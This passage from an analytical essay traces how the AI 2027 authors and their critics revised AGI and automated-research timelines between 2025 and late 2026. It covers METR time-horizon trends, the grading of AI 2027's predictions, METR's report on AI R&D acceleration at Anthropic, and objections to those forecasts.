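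Greenblatt explained that view in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year he had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might produce a jump in ability, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but the jump didn't happen. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, though this could have been a single bump from OpenAI's o3 model followed by a return to the usual pace.

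Greenblatt expected the length of tasks AIs could complete to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AIs would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks in about four years. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he thought was about 25% likely. He then expected another substantial delay, with a median of perhaps two years, before AI could do all research engineering, and a further gap before it could do all AI research. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The disappointments of 2025 had mostly made very early dates less likely, and Kokotajlo's median was early enough to be affected.

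The two still disagreed about how much growth would accelerate. According to Redwood Research, Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that, before AIs could handle month-long tasks, superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt gave this a 10 or 15% chance, and he also expected a longer delay between month-long tasks and automated research engineering.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that he now usually gave his AGI timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

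### The December 2025 model

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI will improve itself after that.

With Lifland's median parameters, the old time horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was not. The new one put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

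- Two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and it had also exaggerated how useful the intermediate AIs would be, partly because of the bug.
- One year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons.
- One year came from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
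- One year came from treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research, where the old model had counted only labour.

Very little of this shift was a response to new results. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected, and the project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Superexponential growth also became more important, and Lifland now gave it a probability of about 90%. With Kokotajlo's parameters, assuming steady doubling instead delayed the forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

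Kokotajlo's intuition was still that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong, and he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He attributed the recent speed-up in METR's trend to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace. He also wasn't sure how close AIs were to learning continually on the job, or to learning from as little data as people do. But he had private information that pointed towards shorter timelines, and he expected to shorten his own within months. He kept the model's median but widened the range, with about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. In January 2026 his median for TED-AI was December 2030.

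He was therefore putting a model he said he did not trust much ahead of an intuition that had served him well in 2021. The argument for this is that the model's errors are at least visible, and critics had just found several. But he chose the model's parameters partly by intuition, so it was not an independent check on him.

Lifland used the same model, but his median for TED-AI was January 2035, about four years later than Kokotajlo's. In April 2025 his median had been 2031. He moved it to 2033 in July because of the corrections to the old model and "downlift", the possibility that AI tools slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. He also adjusted the model's output more than Kokotajlo did. In December he moved the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He moved TED-AI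 1.5 years earlier because the model doesn't include AI's effect on chip development and the wider economy.

### The press stories and the title

In January 2026 several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that some of the stories implied Kokotajlo and his co-authors had been confident about 2027. It said some also compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's output, and mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's when the default settings were Lifland's. Compared like for like, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030.

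The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for the second mistake, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. This lack of prominence is also the best argument for the complaint that the title *AI 2027* misled people. *AI 2027* noted in its first footnote that its authors' medians were somewhat later than the scenario, but it did not give Kokotajlo's, and the table in *Timelines Forecast* covered only Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch. Kokotajlo had publicly posted his 2028 median in February 2025, but a reader of the scenario would have had to search for it. After the articles appeared, the project changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

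## How AI 2027 has been graded, and the return to 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026 by two of the scenario's authors, compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. It gave the numerical predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo put aggregate progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

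Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They picked the measures, estimated some of the outcomes and chose how to combine the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, so they don't seem to have flattered themselves in that choice.

The multiplier can also be used to forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Keeping the multiplier constant is a strong assumption, though. In the story, progress is fast in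 2027 because AI does the research, and a grade for 2025 hardly tests that.

### What was on pace

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The financial predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted, but by the spring of 2026 Lifland thought valuations were roughly back on trend.

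Lifland and Kokotajlo gave two grades for 80% time horizons. They got 1.04 by comparing the data with a run of the April 2025 forecasting model, and 0.66 by comparing the same data with the mismatched curve on the scenario's website. Readers saw the website's curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public prediction.

The worst grade was for uplift, here meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The project put it at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo says uplift grew at about the predicted rate, not 17% of it, but from a lower starting point. After publication, the team lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original one for early 2025. His explanation is reasonable, but uplift drives the story in 2027, and nobody can observe it directly.

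One of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 was that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. Coding agents caught on much faster, as the scenario had predicted.

Lifland and colleagues regraded the scenario in August 2026 and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace, depending on the measures and method used. This range is not directly comparable with the earlier, lower figure of 65%, because the new grading used more data and dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench prediction, which had missed, was among those dropped.

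Lifland and colleagues thought the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and the one for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting chips a high priority. They said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months held up better, since one index of capabilities put the gap at about four months. They also doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as the scenario had described, given what AI agents could now do to computer networks.

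### Outside checks

In autumn 2025 some readers compared the benchmark scores AI 2027 had predicted for August with those of the newest models. AI had nearly reached the predicted scores by the end of September. One reader put the delay at 25%, because this had taken about five months from publication instead of the predicted four. Another thought 40–50% was more likely, because the scores were still a few points short. The second reader also pointed out that AI 2027 had made these predictions only a few months ahead, and that even a committed sceptic would probably not have missed by much more.

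The survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI reviewed is a better comparison, although the AI Futures Project helped write the review. Its respondents made much the same mistakes as *AI 2027*. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and *AI 2027*'s biggest error in the August regrading was also about public attention.

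Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who gave later dates. Some people with late dates expect benchmark results to improve just as quickly but think those results mean less. A good score on forecasts for 2025 therefore does little to show whose AGI date is right.

### April and August 2026

Kokotajlo's dates started to move earlier again in April, when he brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project said AI agents had improved at coding faster than it had expected over the previous three to five months. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut the 80% time horizon he thought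 an Automated Coder would need, from three work-years to one.

These inputs have a large effect on the extrapolation in the previous section. Going from one hour to one work-year takes 10.97 doublings, which at four months each comes to about 44 months, down from 69 with the old inputs. About 19 months of that 25-month reduction come from the shorter doubling time, which was based on data, and six from the lower requirement, which was a judgement about how good one model seemed. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total is about 27 months, down from 40.

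Time horizons had a deeper problem as a basis for forecasting. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. In August Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company to a level that they guess it would have on reaching the milestone. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

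months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The weak point of the forecast is its estimate of present uplift. The forecast moves by two years depending mostly on whether one believes an experiment or a survey of people who use the tools. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey that April. An uplift of 1.2 with Kokotajlo's other inputs gives a forecast of May 2029. An uplift of 4, with the doubling time of 3.5 months that the project derived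 from such surveys, gives May 2027.

Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 with the full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. All three methods gave him similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence because he had only guessed the parameters and left the arithmetic to the model. The project conceded that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views when choosing parameters. His colleagues used the same three methods and got later medians, January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for Brendan Halstead.

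The step from mid-2028 to November 2027 may also be partly a change of question, because the August forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The next change was much larger. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised the work in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

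METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that the pace had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

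The estimate also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that adding recent internal models raised an earlier figure of about 1.7 to 1.9. He thought one could still argue from public models alone that a single model had jumped ahead and the trend had otherwise not changed.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This guess connects the report to Kokotajlo's forecast, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz took this to mean that the full case was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.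 In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

### The November forecast

A pace of 1.9 times the historical rate is an excess of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that excess, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues used this figure in their 10 November update and calculated that it put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Uplift had been the scenario's worst grade in February, but nine months later it was the reason for saying that reality was ahead of the scenario. The same calculation with METR's figure for all developers gives 1.3.

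Their August model had not seen this coming. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In August he had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
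|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
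| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date gets later if the simulations must also show a speedup of only 1.2 in May. The methods' agreement is less impressive than the table suggests, because they rely heavily on METR's report and Anthropic's own data. If AI's share of the speedup is much smaller than METR guessed, several of the dates are too early.

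A surprising measurement should move a forecaster less if it is less reliable. Suppose someone puts 90% on a model in which a speedup this large has a 4% chance, and 10% on a faster model in which it has a 50% chance. If the measurement is certainly right, the probability of the faster model rises from 10% to 58%. If there is a 20% chance that METR would report such a speedup even when the true one was smaller, it rises only to 22%. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as their biggest single source, but not their only one. They also looked into why their August model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

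Kokotajlo stated his own position most clearly on Patel's podcast on 27 November, where he said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029. That implies a median late in 2027, about a year earlier than his August figure for a Superhuman AI Researcher. He has the earliest dates of any author on the project, so he may be at the top of its 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028. If he is, his TED-AI median is also in 2027.

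### Is AI causing the speedup?

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but withdrew much of that support in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR had found that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain much of the faster progress, but it had not ruled out the computing power used for experiments. Under a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thought it very likely that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments, since a company has good reason to do this when its researchers become more productive.

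He also argued that the necessary uplift is implausibly large. In Greenblatt's model, a speedup of about 1.6 times from AI's labour alone requires every researcher to work as if seven times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a company with a fourfold speedup would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup, Greenblatt thought even that very unlikely. Tadepalli calculated that a sevenfold speedup implies Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

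OpenAI had asked its researchers a question like this. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted this into a speedup of about 1.3 in labour and only 1.10–1.12 in overall progress. He expected the true speedup to be somewhat higher, and it probably is, because the question compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, rather than with no AI. But the choice of baseline can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 7, and that gap is the best public reason to doubt METR's 80%.

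Tadepalli added that Google DeepMind had nearly caught up with the leaders in public models. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, catching up should have been hard.

### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam made a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared forecasts of time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their internal work. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either. For 1 September, METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown far more slowly between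 June and October than forecast.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. The evidence counts heavily against reading METR's horizons as the length of job one can hand to an AI. It would have weakened Kokotajlo's April forecast more than his November one, which starts from an estimate of how fast AI is improving, though that estimate itself comes from benchmarks. An AI that often fails at twelve-minute tasks in a real company also seems some way from replacing the researchers there. Anthropic had not released comparable data, and its models may do better.

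### From automated research to superintelligence

Even if AI can soon do all AI research, it might not quickly match top experts at everything else. Tadepalli pointed out that METR's report has no bearing on this step, which is where many people who expect AGI later disagree with the project. Progress in other fields might have to wait for data that only those fields can supply. Kokotajlo answered in the podcast that limitations such as AI's need for so much data will "melt away relatively quickly" once research speeds up. The November evidence doesn't test this prediction about what automated researchers will discover.

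Davidson, whose toy model the project had used, was more cautious than the project's team. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. It does not test the milder view that a chip shortage caps the speedup at several times today's pace.

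Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thought that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their views earlier, because the companies had been describing a speedup for months. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks before the report.

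Erdil, by now at Google DeepMind, moved least. He told Patel that the main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement helps them find the next, for many orders of magnitude before the gains run out. Patel summarised Erdil's chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 as about 20%, and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. Both men considered this a fairly small difference. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on the alternative would raise it to 50%. Erdil didn't think anyone had such evidence yet.
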